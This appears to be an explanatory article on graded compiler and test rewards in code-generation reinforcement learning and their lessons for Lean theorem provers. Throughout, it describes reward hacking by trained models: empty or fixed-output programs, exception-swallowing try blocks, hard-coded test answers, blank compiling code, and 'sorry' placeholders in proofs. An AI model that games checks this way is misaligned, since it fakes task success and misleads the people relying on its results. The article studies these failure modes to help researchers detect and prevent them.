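# Compiler-error rewards in code-generation reinforcement learning and what they show for theorem provers

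## How compilers, tests and proof checkers grade an attempt

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its output and making high-scoring output more likely. When the output is a computer program, the score can come from a compiler or interpreter, which reports errors in the code, and from tests, which compare the program's answers with known ones. The simplest score is a *binary reward*, which depends only on whether the whole attempt succeeded. Some researchers instead use an *error-graded reward*, which also gives failed attempts different scores according to the kind, number or place of their errors. A program that runs but returns a wrong answer may then score higher than one that does not run. Researchers have since applied the same idea to models that write formal mathematical proofs, because the software that checks those proofs also reports errors.

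A model that earns more reward for milder failures might learn the task, or it might learn only to fail mildly. The second outcome would be *gaming*, which means raising the reward without making progress on the task the reward stands for. How much a model can game the reward depends on what the checking tools can detect and on how training turns a score into a change in the model.

### One Python program, three checks

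Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a model writes this:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Python first parses the text, which means working out its grammatical structure. If the model had left out the colon after `for x in xs`, the parser would have stopped with a syntax error and nothing would have run. A fault found before the program runs is a *compile error*, which in Python means little more than bad syntax. The reported position of the fault is only approximate. In an example from the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* page, the parser points at the word `print`, although the fault is a missing colon just before it.

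Now suppose the last line reads `return bets`. The grammar is fine, so the parser accepts the program, but it crashes with a *runtime error* when Python reaches that line and finds no variable of that name. The Python documentation's *Execution model* page explains that Python looks up such names while the program runs, not when it compiles. Type mistakes also surface only at runtime. If the function began with `best = "0"`, which is text instead of a number, the comparison `x > best` would crash on any list with something in it. On an empty list, the loop body would never execute, and the function would return the text without any error.

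C compilers and Lean, the proof language discussed below, reject undeclared names and many type errors before anything runs. The grade for a misspelled variable therefore depends on the language, and in Python it can also depend on the line. If the model misspells `best` where it assigns a value (`bets = x`), Python creates a new variable called `bets`. The program then runs to the end and returns 0 every time, because `best` keeps its initial value.

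The last check is the *unit test*, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct output. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early system of this kind, used such tests. Suppose the tests here are the list 3, 1, 2 with the answer 3, and the list 5 with the answer 5. The original program passes both but is still wrong, because it returns 0 for the list −4, −2. The parser and the interpreter cannot detect this fault, since the text is a valid program for a slightly different task. A unit test would expose it only if every number in the list were negative.

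Le and colleagues sorted programs into four outcomes (compile error, runtime error, failed test, all tests passed), with rewards rising in that order. The order is reasonable in that a program has to compile before it can pass a test, but it can give the worse of two attempts a higher reward. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that ends in `return bets` instead of `return best` crashes, even though fixing the typo would make it nearly correct. A program whose whole body is `return 0` makes no attempt at the task, yet it scores higher because it runs and only fails its tests. A model could also wrap the faulty line in a Python `try` statement that returns 0 on any error, which would turn the crash into a wrong answer and raise the reward without bringing the program any closer to finding the largest number.

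### How a score changes the model

The model in training is the *policy*: a probability distribution over the programs or proofs it may write. In *policy-gradient* training, the policy writes some attempts, the tools score them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights so that the better attempts become likelier and the worse ones less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the core of the method in one line, which for a whole attempt $a$ at a problem $s$ reads

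$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy writes $a$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt likelier. $\Psi$ measures how good the attempt was. A positive value moves the weights in that direction, and a negative value moves them the opposite way. The formula doesn't include the reason for a high score, so a program that runs because it is nearly right gets the same push as one that runs because it does nothing, if their scores are the same.

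Raw scores are a poor choice for $\Psi$. If every score were positive, the update would reinforce every sampled attempt, even the worst, and the outcome would depend heavily on which attempts were sampled. The usual remedy is to subtract a reference score, called a *baseline*, so that only attempts that score above it gain probability. The difference, sometimes rescaled, is the *advantage*. As long as the baseline does not depend on the particular attempt, its contribution to the update averages to zero, so subtracting it reduces noise in the update without changing its expected direction.

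The baseline also makes every grade relative to the policy's average. Early in training, when most attempts do not even compile, a mild failure such as the do-nothing program described above scores better than average, so training makes it more likely. Later, when most attempts pass, the same program scores below average and training makes it less likely.

Most of these methods add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy's output distribution moves away from the starting model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A frozen copy of the starting model supplies the reference probabilities, and the penalty grows with how much more likely an output is under the policy than under the copy. This discourages strange text that happens to score well. It does much less to discourage tricks that the starting model already writes often, such as those using `try` statements,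 which are common in ordinary Python.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the variant that many recent systems use, Group Relative Policy Optimization or *GRPO*. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO dispenses with it. The policy writes a group of attempts at the same problem (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and the group's average score serves as the baseline. The method then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

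$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Every token of attempt $i$ receives this same advantage, whichever part of the program caused the failure.

### When every attempt fails

Under a binary reward, if every attempt in a group fails, every score is 0, so the mean and each advantage are also 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A group in which every attempt succeeds also contributes nothing. If each of $G$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, they all succeed or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred tries, all eight attempts in a group of eight fail about 92% of the time.

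In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often all attempts at a problem receive the same reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem. Of the 800 groups of attempts logged in one run, 54.75% failed entirely and 14.5% succeeded entirely, so the model learned nothing from more than two thirds of the groups. Over seven runs, average accuracy on the test problems rose only from 25.5% before training to 28.4% after it.

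*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares two versions of GRPO across many training checkpoints and finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model fails more problems outright, whatever makes it worse. Nie and colleagues' result is easier to interpret because they changed only the advantage formula.

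Instead of grading errors, they replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that a correct attempt always gets +1 and a wrong one always gets −1. When every attempt in a group fails, the update now pushes the policy away from those attempts, which on average makes a correct answer more likely. Accuracy with groups of four rose to 73.8%. Ordinary GRPO also recovered, reaching 81.7% with groups of eight. The claim that a binary reward provides no learning signal when every sample fails is therefore true with a group-average baseline, but not in general. The fixed reference still helps little on problems that the policy almost never solves, because the expected push from an all-fail group is proportional to how fast the success probability changes with the weights, and for those problems that rate is close to zero.

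Error grading is meant for these very hard problems. If one failed program crashes and another returns a wrong answer, an error-graded reward gives them different scores, so the scores in the group vary again and the update has a direction. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) identify sparse feedback as the main challenge in generating code from a written description. They recommend adding extra signals to address this, provided the signals stay aligned with the final test results.

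GRPO makes that condition harder to meet than it sounds. If one of four attempts passes under a binary reward of 0 or 1, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. The advantages are the same if three attempts crash and the fourth returns a wrong answer, under a reward that gives 0 for a crash and only 0.1 for a wrong answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the difference in scale, so the update pushes towards the wrong answer as hard as it would towards a correct program. Without that division, the push would be a tenth as large.

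If one of the four attempts succeeds and the scores are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the advantage of the wrong answer that scored 0.1 drops to about −0.42, and the policy learns to avoid it. GRPO therefore rewards milder failures mainly on problems that the model cannot yet solve, which are the problems designers introduced the grades for.

### One Lean proof, from parser to kernel

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Here is a small theorem with a three-line proof. It states that if $p$ and $q$ both hold, then $q$ and $p$ both hold:

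```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The line that begins with `theorem` is the statement. Each line below it is a *tactic*, an instruction that transforms or closes the current goal (something still to prove). The name `h` refers to the assumption that $p$ and $q$ hold.

Lean parses the text much as Python does, and a missing bracket produces an error at this stage. The next stage is *elaboration*, which translates the user's syntax into Lean's much simpler core language, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter. The elaborator fills in the types and other details that the author left implicit. When it reaches `by`, it runs the tactics, as described on the reference's *Running Tactics* page. The proof starts with one goal, `q ∧ p`. The tactic `constructor` splits it into two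 goals, `q` and `p`. The next line closes `q` with the right half of the assumption, and the last line closes `p` with the left half. A proof is complete when a tactic succeeds and leaves no goals, according to the reference's *Tactic Proofs* chapter.

Most errors occur during elaboration. If the model writes `g.right` where no `g` exists, Lean reports an unknown identifier immediately, whereas Python would raise an error only when the line ran. If the model uses `h.left` as a proof of `q`, Lean reports a type mismatch. The Lean Language Reference's *Error Explanations* page lists fourteen named errors, including names that Lean cannot resolve and types that it cannot infer, and a reward designer could in principle assign a different penalty to each.

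Deleting the last line of the proof leaves two tactics that both succeed, but the goal `p` is still open, so Lean rejects the theorem. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes Lean as certifying each tactic that raises no error as locally sound, but accepting the whole proof only if the sequence resolves every goal.

The number of errors is a poor guide to how much is wrong with a proof. When Lean fails to elaborate part of a proof, it logs an error and fills the gap with a placeholder so that it can continue. Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* notes that these placeholders tend to suppress further errors, so one error may reflect one fault or several.

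An author can also write the placeholder, `sorry`, by hand to close the current goal. If the last line of the proof above were `sorry`, Lean would produce a warning but no error, as the Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* page describes. `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything. A reward that only counted errors would therefore give full marks to a proof consisting of just `sorry`.

Checking for warnings closes most of this gap. But a theorem can look finished in the editor even when a helper lemma it uses depends on `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* page therefore recommends `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from lemmas and any the author invented.

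The last stage is the *kernel*, a small program that checks the elaborator's output against the rules of Lean's logic. Tactics only build a proof term, here the pair of `h.right` and `h.left`. The kernel verifies that term independently, so a bug in a tactic should lead to a confusing error message rather than a false theorem.

The kernel has also had faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) release note describes a bug that let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get a proof of any statement accepted. Patrick Hulin found the bug in July 2026 with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean developers fixed it. It did not affect comparator, a tool that builds a proof in isolation and then checks it against a trusted copy of the statement. The Lean Language Reference places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones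 and treats comparator as the gold standard for checking such proofs.

### What a pass establishes

Successful compilation is therefore weak evidence that a Python program is correct, somewhat stronger evidence for a C program, and nearly sufficient for a Lean proof. Tests check a program's behaviour on only a sample of inputs. The function `largest` has infinitely many possible inputs, so a program can pass two tests and still be wrong on other inputs. A theorem's statement, however, is the full specification of its proof. The statement of `and_flip` covers every $p$ and $q$, so once the kernel has accepted a proof without suspect axioms, no case is left untested. It also doesn't matter which proof the model found because, as the Lean Language Reference points out, any proof of a proposition serves as well as another, whereas a program must pick out the intended result.

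The guarantee has two limits. First, the theorem statement may not express what its author meant, and the kernel cannot detect this. Second, the guarantee covers only finished proofs, but an error-graded reward also gives credit for unfinished ones, where Lean certifies only that particular steps are legal. For example, the line `have h2 := h` gives the assumption in `and_flip` a second name. It raises no error, and Kim and Yun would count it as a verified step. A model could repeat the line a hundred times with different names, and the goal `q ∧ p` would still be open.

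## CodeRL: four grades from compile error to passed tests

In 2022, Salesforce researchers published CodeRL, which gives programs one of four grades of success or failure. Its main model, which had 770 million parameters and solved fewer than 3% of its test problems on the first attempt, is now outdated. But other groups reused the same four reward values on larger models through 2024.

Le and colleagues trained and tested CodeRL on APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites, half for training and half for testing. The problems range in difficulty from introductory to interview to competition level. On average, a problem comes with 21 unit tests, 23 correct Python solutions and a description of about 290 words. The description often includes a few example tests, but the model is not given the others. A program solves a problem only if it passes every test.

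Le and colleagues started with CodeT5, a language model for code. They first trained it on the human-written solutions for up to ten passes through the data. This *supervised* training makes each token of a known solution more likely and involves no reward. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programs it had generated.

### The reward and its baseline

A program $W$ receives one of four rewards:

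$$r(W) = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if it does not compile} \\ -0.6 & \text{if it crashes} \\ -0.3 & \text{if it runs but fails any test} \\ +1.0 & \text{if it passes every test} \end{cases}$$

Le and colleagues call this definition heuristic and do not derive the numbers. Turning a compile error into a crash adds 0.4 to the reward, turning a crash into a wrong answer adds 0.3, and turning a wrong answer into a program that passes every test adds 1.3. Passing only some of the tests earns nothing extra, so a program that passes 19 of 20 scores −0.3, the same as one that prints nothing.

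The baseline is the grade of a second program for the same problem. The model writes it by *greedy decoding*, which means choosing the likeliest token at every step instead of drawing tokens at random. Training subtracts the greedy program's grade from the sampled program's grade, which gives these values:

| Sampled program | Greedy program does not compile | Greedy program crashes | Greedy program fails a test | Greedy program passes |
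|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Crashes | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Fails a test | +0.7 | +0.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Passes | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.3 | 0 |

Three of the six positive values belong to programs that do not work, because Le and colleagues wanted the model to "explore imperfect programs" as long as they beat the baseline. If both programs fail a test, the value is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison, even if one of them is a single character away from being correct.

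### The critic

One stray space can make a Python program invalid. If training lowers the probability of every token equally, it also penalizes the correct code around the space. To penalize tokens more selectively, Le and colleagues added a *critic*, a second, smaller network that reads a problem and a program and predicts which of the four outcomes the program will have. They trained it on programs sampled from the supervised model, labelled with their real outcomes, and on the human solutions, labelled as passing. A critic built on the small version of GPT-2 predicted the outcome of sampled programs with over 75% accuracy.

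With the critic included, the gradient of the training loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{rl} \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{W^s \sim p_\theta}\Big[\big(r(W^s) - r(W^b)\big)\sum_t \hat q_\phi(w^s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s_t \mid w^s_{1:t-1}, D)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the problem description, $W^s$ is the sampled program, $w^s_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $W^b$ is the greedy program. The policy $p_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sampled programs, which Le and colleagues estimate from a single sample at each step. The minus sign is there because the optimizer minimizes the loss.

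The difference $r(W^s) - r(W^b)$ is the value from the table, and its sign sets the same update direction for every token in the program. The middle factor, $\hat q_\phi(w^s_t)$, is the critic's weight for the token $w^s_t$. The last factor is the gradient term from the policy-gradient formula, taken for that one token.

The critic predicts an outcome by pooling its internal representations of all the tokens into one. To weight a single token, Le and colleagues apply the critic's output layer to that token's representation alone and use the resulting probability of the actual outcome. If a program crashed, for example, a token at which the critic gives a crash a probability of 0.8 gets four times the weight of a token at which it gives 0.2.

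*Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) argues that the critic learned to judge whole programs, so using it to score single tokens does not fully match its training. The weights are therefore a rough guide to which token caused the failure. They also don't prevent reward gaming. Because the weights are probabilities, they are never negative, so they change the size of each token's update but not its direction. If a useless program scores above the baseline, all its tokens become more likely.

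Le and colleagues kept training on the supervised loss alongside the reinforcement learning loss, with equal weight, instead of adding a KL penalty to the formula. Unlike a KL penalty, the supervised loss pulls the model towards correct programs that people wrote.

### What the ablations measured

An *ablation* removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Le and colleagues ran several ablations on CodeT5 and reported pass@k, the percentage of test problems that the model solves within $k$ attempts.

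| Training after the supervised stage | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| More supervised training only | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcement learning loss only | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| CodeRL without the baseline | 1.36 | 1.94 |
| CodeRL without the critic | 1.62 | 2.44 |
| Full CodeRL | 2.20 | 3.10 |

The last three rows suggest that both the baseline and the critic help. Le and colleagues attribute the poor result without a baseline to raw rewards, which penalize every incorrect program, even one that improves on what the model usually writes. But the model already solved 2.00% of problems before any of this training (first row), so training without a baseline or without a critic made it worse. Full CodeRL gained only 0.2 points, or ten more problems out of 5,000.

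The reinforcement learning loss alone also lowered the score, from 2.00% to 1.64%. Le and colleagues attribute the drop to vanishing gradients, meaning updates too small to teach the model anything. The baseline probably contributes, since the update is exactly zero whenever the sampled and greedy programs get the same grade. The drop is not general, however, since the same loss alone raised the score of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, from 1.12% to 1.18%.

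These ablations show that the baseline and critic help when the reward has four grades, but none of them replaces the four grades with a binary reward, so they don't show that grading the errors helped.

The best-known CodeRL result, a pass@1 of 2.69%, is even weaker evidence about the reward, because it includes *critic sampling*, a procedure that runs after training. The model writes a batch of programs and runs them on the example tests in the problem description. If some programs pass, a critic picks promising opening sections and the model rewrites the rest. If none pass, a separate repair model receives the most promising failed program and its error type. With 1,000 attempts per problem, critic sampling raised the share of solved problems from 17.78% to 20.98% without further reinforcement learning.

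### Fewer compile errors, more crashes

Le and colleagues also sorted 200 programs per test problem by outcome, with and without CodeRL training. After CodeRL, more programs passed and fewer failed to compile. Compile errors fell more on interview and competition problems than on introductory ones. Fewer programs ran to the end and failed a test, but more crashed. Le and colleagues attribute the additional crashes to programs that now compile but still contain faults that appear when they run.

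A program that crashes instead of failing to compile earns 0.4 more reward, but it still doesn't solve the problem. This is not gaming the reward, because a program must compile before it can pass the tests. But the pass rate stayed very low, so most of the change was from one kind of failure to another, and a rising average reward would have been a poor measure of how many problems the model could solve.

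In the appendix's failure analysis, over 90% of the compile errors were ordinary syntax errors, and only about one in ten involved tabs or indentation. The most common crashes came from out-of-range list indexes, unsuitable values and mismatched types. Many programs crashed before running their main algorithm, while still reading the test input, for instance because they expected a different number of elements.

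### When an empty program pays better

The `try` trick described earlier can hide a crash of that kind. Suppose the task is to print the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

```python
try:
    a, b = map(int, input().split())
    print(gcd(a, b))
except Exception:
    pass
```

The program never imports `gcd`, so calling it raises an error. The `try` statement hides the error, so the program prints nothing and scores −0.3 instead of −0.6. A program containing only `pass` would also score −0.3.

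How good does an honest attempt have to be to beat the empty program? Suppose it passes with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes. Its expected reward is

$$1.0\,p - 0.6\,(1-p) = 1.6p - 0.6.$$

This exceeds the empty program's −0.3 only if $p$ is above 18.75%. If the honest attempt fails by not compiling, its expected reward is $2p - 1$, and $p$ must be above 35%.

Real attempts fail in all three ways. If a share $c$ of them crash and a share $e$ do not compile, the empty program pays better when

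$$1.3\,p < 0.3\,c + 0.7\,e.$$

Attempts that run and give a wrong answer drop out, because they already score the same as the empty program.

Before reinforcement learning, CodeT5 solved about 2% of the APPS test problems: 6.6% at introductory level, 1.0% at interview level and 0.3% at competition level, all far below 18.75%. At a pass rate of 2%, the empty program earns a higher average reward than a real attempt once about 9% of attempts crash or about 4% fail to compile. The pass rate on the training problems may have been higher, because the model had already been trained on their solutions.

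The greedy baseline does not remove the incentive to write empty programs. An empty program gets +0.3 if the greedy program crashes and +0.7 if it does not compile, so training makes empty programs more likely. Once the greedy program is itself empty, another empty program gets 0 and the reinforcement stops. Honest attempts then get −0.3 for a crash, −0.7 for a compile error, and +1.3 only if they pass. On average, training makes honest attempts less likely exactly when the inequality above holds.

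Wrapping a real attempt in `try` is a better trick than writing nothing, because the attempt keeps its chance of passing. The wrapper adds 0.3 times the probability of a crash to the expected reward, whatever the pass rate. It cannot hide a compile error, because Python doesn't run any of a program that fails to compile.

### Did the model learn the trick?

Le and colleagues do not report any empty or exception-swallowing programs. Their failure analysis covered only programs that crashed or did not compile, so it could not have included these, which do neither.

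The outcome shares are more informative. If the model had widely learned to swallow exceptions or print nothing, crashes would have become rarer and failed tests more common, but the opposite happened. These tricks clearly did not become widespread, though the averages could hide a few programs that used them.

One likely reason is how Le and colleagues sampled the training programs. They appear to have sampled them once, from the supervised model, and then fine-tuned on that fixed set. Gaming usually grows when a model is rewarded for a trick, produces it more often as a result, and is rewarded again. This can't happen with a fixed set, because the model's new outputs are never rewarded. The supervised loss also discouraged gaming by training the model towards human solutions, which rarely need a `try` statement that hides every error. The model's small size may also have mattered, and researchers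 later observed larger coding models catching exceptions to hide failures.

The model could probably already write programs that print nothing. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) examined the failures of three open code models with about seven billion parameters on APPS-style problems. Roughly a quarter of the failed programs printed nothing, often because they computed a value but didn't print it. Training would therefore only have to make such programs more frequent.

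A later experiment supports the view that CodeRL's training method, rather than its reward, prevented the problem. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to write Lua programs. In one variant they gave a reward of 1 for passing all tests, 0.2 for running without an error but printing a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The break-even point for a program that prints something useless is 20%, almost the same as CodeRL's 18.75%. Before training, the model solved 11% of the Lua problems on a related benchmark.

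This time the model exploited the reward. The partial credit rose faster during training than the credit for correct programs. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues read the output, they found many programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", which the model often presented as a "draft" answer. They also mention empty programs. On 105 held-out problems, the model trained with a binary reward solved 24.76%, while two runs with partial credit solved 13.33% and 15.62%. The difference was smaller on a second, larger benchmark, where one of the two runs scored within the range of ordinary runs, so the programs are stronger evidence of the exploit than the scores.

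Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used GRPO with 32 fresh attempts per problem and no KL penalty or supervised loss to restrain the loop described above. GRPO also amplifies small differences between failures when no attempt in the group passes. The two systems differ in too many ways to say which factor was decisive, but CodeRL's clean record is not evidence that its four grades are safe.

Le and colleagues did foresee a different kind of gaming on MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems on which they tested CodeRL in addition to APPS. Each problem description includes all three tests that the model's program must pass, which they note might occasionally encourage a model to hard-code the answers with an `if` statement. They still kept the tests visible so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, and they do not say how often hard-coding occurred. CodeRL scored 63.0% on MBPP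 with 80 attempts per problem, compared with 60.2% for the same model without CodeRL.

Any hard-coding there would have inflated the test score without affecting training, because the reinforcement learning used only APPS. Hard-coding would not have helped on APPS either, since a program that answers only the visible examples fails the hidden tests and scores −0.3. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave partial credit for passing only the visible tests, their models learned to hard-code the answers.

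### Later users of the four grades

*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the system PPOCoder, uses the same four grades for problems that have tests. *RLTF* (2023) goes further by dividing errors into types and tracing some of them to a particular line.

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined the same grades with PPO and a KL penalty. It trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, on APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS with 7,456 problems. The cleaning was necessary because some APPS problems had missing inputs or outputs, or reference solutions that did not run, which made grades based on their tests unreliable.

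This model was much stronger than CodeT5, which changes the incentive. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 49.4% of introductory problems, 18.7% of interview problems and 3.6% of competition problems. On introductory problems, honest attempts clearly score higher on average than empty programs. On interview problems, the two score about the same if every failed attempt crashes, and honest attempts score higher if most failures are wrong answers. On competition problems, empty programs score higher once about 16% of attempts crash. Within a single training run, the reward can therefore be fairly safe on easy problems but risk encouraging empty programs on hard ones.

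StepCoder's training schedule probably also helped, although Dou and colleagues designed it for another purpose. At first the model receives most of a correct solution and writes only the end. The part it has to write grows as its success rate improves. This keeps $p$ high early in training, when an empty program would otherwise be most attractive. StepCoder raised the overall pass rate from 29.2% to 36.1%, while ordinary PPO reached 31.7%.

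As with CodeRL, compile errors fell, and crashes and wrong answers remained the more common failures. Dou and colleagues put crashes and wrong answers into one category in this analysis, so the chart could not show whether the model had turned crashes into wrong answers by swallowing exceptions.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs*, applied the four grades to eight programming languages, including Python, Java, Go and Bash. They used the same reward values throughout, but a mistake's grade can depend on the language. A misspelled variable usually scores −0.6 in Python but −1.0 in Java or Go, where it is a compile error. As more honest failures become compile errors, the break-even pass rate rises from 18.75% towards 35%. Their model started with pass rates between 2.4% in Bash and 10.5% in Java, so an empty program could have scored better on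 average than an honest attempt in all eight languages.

The system in *FALCON* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) adopts CodeRL's grades and adds further terms. One of them rises from −0.3 to 1.0 with the share of tests a program passes, so it distinguishes a nearly correct program from a useless one, which CodeRL's grades do not. It also creates a new way to game the reward. On a problem with yes-or-no answers, a program that always prints "NO" might pass half the tests and receive +0.35 from this term.

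Li and colleagues also list APPS results for several systems based on the 770-million-parameter CodeT5. FALCON has a pass@1 of 3.50%, RLTF 3.27%, CodeRL 2.69% and PPOCoder 1.32%. CodeRL scores about twice as high as PPOCoder, although both use the same four grades. The table also gives 1.05% for CodeT5 without reinforcement learning, about half of what Le and colleagues measured for their improved CodeT5. Much of the gap between the systems may therefore come from their starting models and from critic sampling.

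Sijwali and Saha changed the grades themselves because of the silent programs they had found. Their functional reward is 0 for a syntax error, 0.2 for a program that parses but crashes, 0.4 for one that runs silently, and 0.6 for one that prints anything. Passing tests adds up to 0.4 more. A silent program now earns less than one that prints, but a program that prints a meaningless character still earns 0.6. A genuine attempt that either passes all its tests or crashes has to pass more than half the time to earn more than that on average, so the incentive to game the reward is stronger than in CodeRL. Their evaluation used only 20 problems, and the best version passed at least one test on just one of them, which is too little evidence to show whether the model exploited the reward for printing.

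In their survey, Masud and colleagues place CodeRL among the systems that take their reward from execution, the source they consider most dependable. They advise using execution as the main reward wherever good tests exist, and never letting other signals make up for a failed test. They associate reward hacking mainly with learned preference scores, but Agnostics is a counterexample, because its partial credit came entirely from running the code. Whether a program runs without crashing can be checked objectively, but it is only a proxy for correctness.

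Masud and colleagues' advice on reporting addresses this problem better. They ask researchers to check during training whether reward and accuracy diverge, and to test each part of the reward against the final measure of success. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did both, which is how they found the exploit and why they returned to a binary reward. The equivalent for CodeRL would have been to track the share of programs in each grade throughout training and to run the same system once with a binary reward.

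## CompCoder and PPOCoder: rewards for code that compiles

CodeRL could reserve its top reward for programs that pass their tests because APPS problems come with tests. Most published code has no tests, but a compiler can still check it. In 2022 and 2023, two groups trained small models on such code, with rewards based mainly on whether their output compiled. Their systems, CompCoder and PPOCoder, are long outdated, but they worked on nearly the same completion task, and their results show what a model learns when compiling is most or all of the goal.

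### CompCoder and the blank program

*Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds CompCoder on CodeGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on source code. The paper takes 50,000 Python functions, each 64 to 96 tokens long, removes the last 25 tokens of each and trains the model to complete them. The reward is +1 if the completed function compiles and −1 if it does not. The test for compilation uses Python's `codeop` module, which checks the syntax without running the code, so a completion with undefined names can still earn +1.

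Wang and colleagues noticed that a string of spaces also compiles. A model that has to write a whole program from a description can therefore collect the full reward for a blank output. In the completion task, the trick depends on where the cut falls. Take a small function:

```python
def area(w, h):
    a = w * h
    return a
```

If the cut removes only the last line, the rest is already valid Python, so a blank completion earns +1. If the cut falls just after `w *`, a blank completion leaves a syntax error, but any name or number fixes it.

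According to Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning is good at exploiting this reward, and the resulting code compiles but strays far from what the model originally learned to write. They give no counts or samples, so it is unclear how common blank outputs became. The incentive to produce them is stronger than in CodeRL, where a correct program earns more than an empty one. Here a blank completion earns +1, the same as a perfect one, so a real attempt can never earn more than a blank.

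Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues documented a similar failure in more detail in an earlier paper, *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* (2021). They trained a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on 713,000 short Python functions and had it write new ones without any description of what they should do. About 56% of the new functions compiled. The researchers then trained the model with a reward of 1 for compiling and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. The compilation rate rose quickly, but the functions became shorter and simpler, and most were one-liners. A typical one, `summary`, only returned `self._series`. The model could raise its reward by writing less, because short code has fewer places for a syntax error.

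Korbak and colleagues also tried a reward meant to keep the code natural. Code that compiled received a reward proportional to how likely the original model was to write it. The policy collapsed onto a single function, a two-line setter called `set_OwnerId`, and all the printed samples are copies of it. Rewarding likely text does not preserve variety because it favours the single most likely text.

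### CompCoder's guards

Wang and colleagues added several protections against blank code. One is a KL penalty, which changes the reward for an output $t$ given an input $s$ to

$$r'(s,t) = r(s,t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(t \mid s)}{\rho(t \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is a reference copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the policy that maximizes the average of this reward:

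$$\pi^*(t \mid s) \;\propto\; \rho(t \mid s)\, e^{r(s,t)/\beta}.$$

Every output that compiles gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so blanks do not become more common relative to other compiling code. Suppose half of the reference model's completions for some input compile and one in a thousand is blank. With a small $\beta$, nearly all completions compile at the optimum, and about one in five hundred is blank. The penalty leaves some blanks but removes the incentive to produce them in place of other compiling code.

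This optimum is close to the target Korbak and colleagues chose, which is the original model restricted to code that compiles. They trained towards that target with a different method, which raised the compilation rate, preserved the variety of the code and made it only slightly shorter.

Real training may not reach the optimum. Wang and colleagues mention an imbalance between the reward and the penalty that makes training less stable. They also update the reference model during training. If a trick becomes more common in one epoch, the next reference model produces it more often, so the penalty for using it is smaller. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes omit the KL penalty.

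Two further rules stop the model from earning a reward for blank output. The model has to write at least as many tokens as the cut removed, or at least 96 tokens when it writes a whole program, and an output made only of whitespace counts as a failure. But if the given code already compiles, the model could still earn +1 with 25 tokens of comment or a row of `pass` statements. Wang and colleagues do not report either trick.

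CompCoder also trains the generator jointly with a *discriminator*, a small network that uses the generator's internal representation of a program to predict whether it compiles. The training labels come from compiling the generator's own five likeliest outputs. Even a perfect discriminator would not ensure quality, because it would label a blank program as compilable. The other half of the joint loss, ordinary supervised training on the endings that people wrote, protects against such outputs. In each epoch, reinforcement learning uses a random 5% of the training data and this joint stage uses all of it, so the model is trained far more to imitate programmers than to satisfy the compiler.

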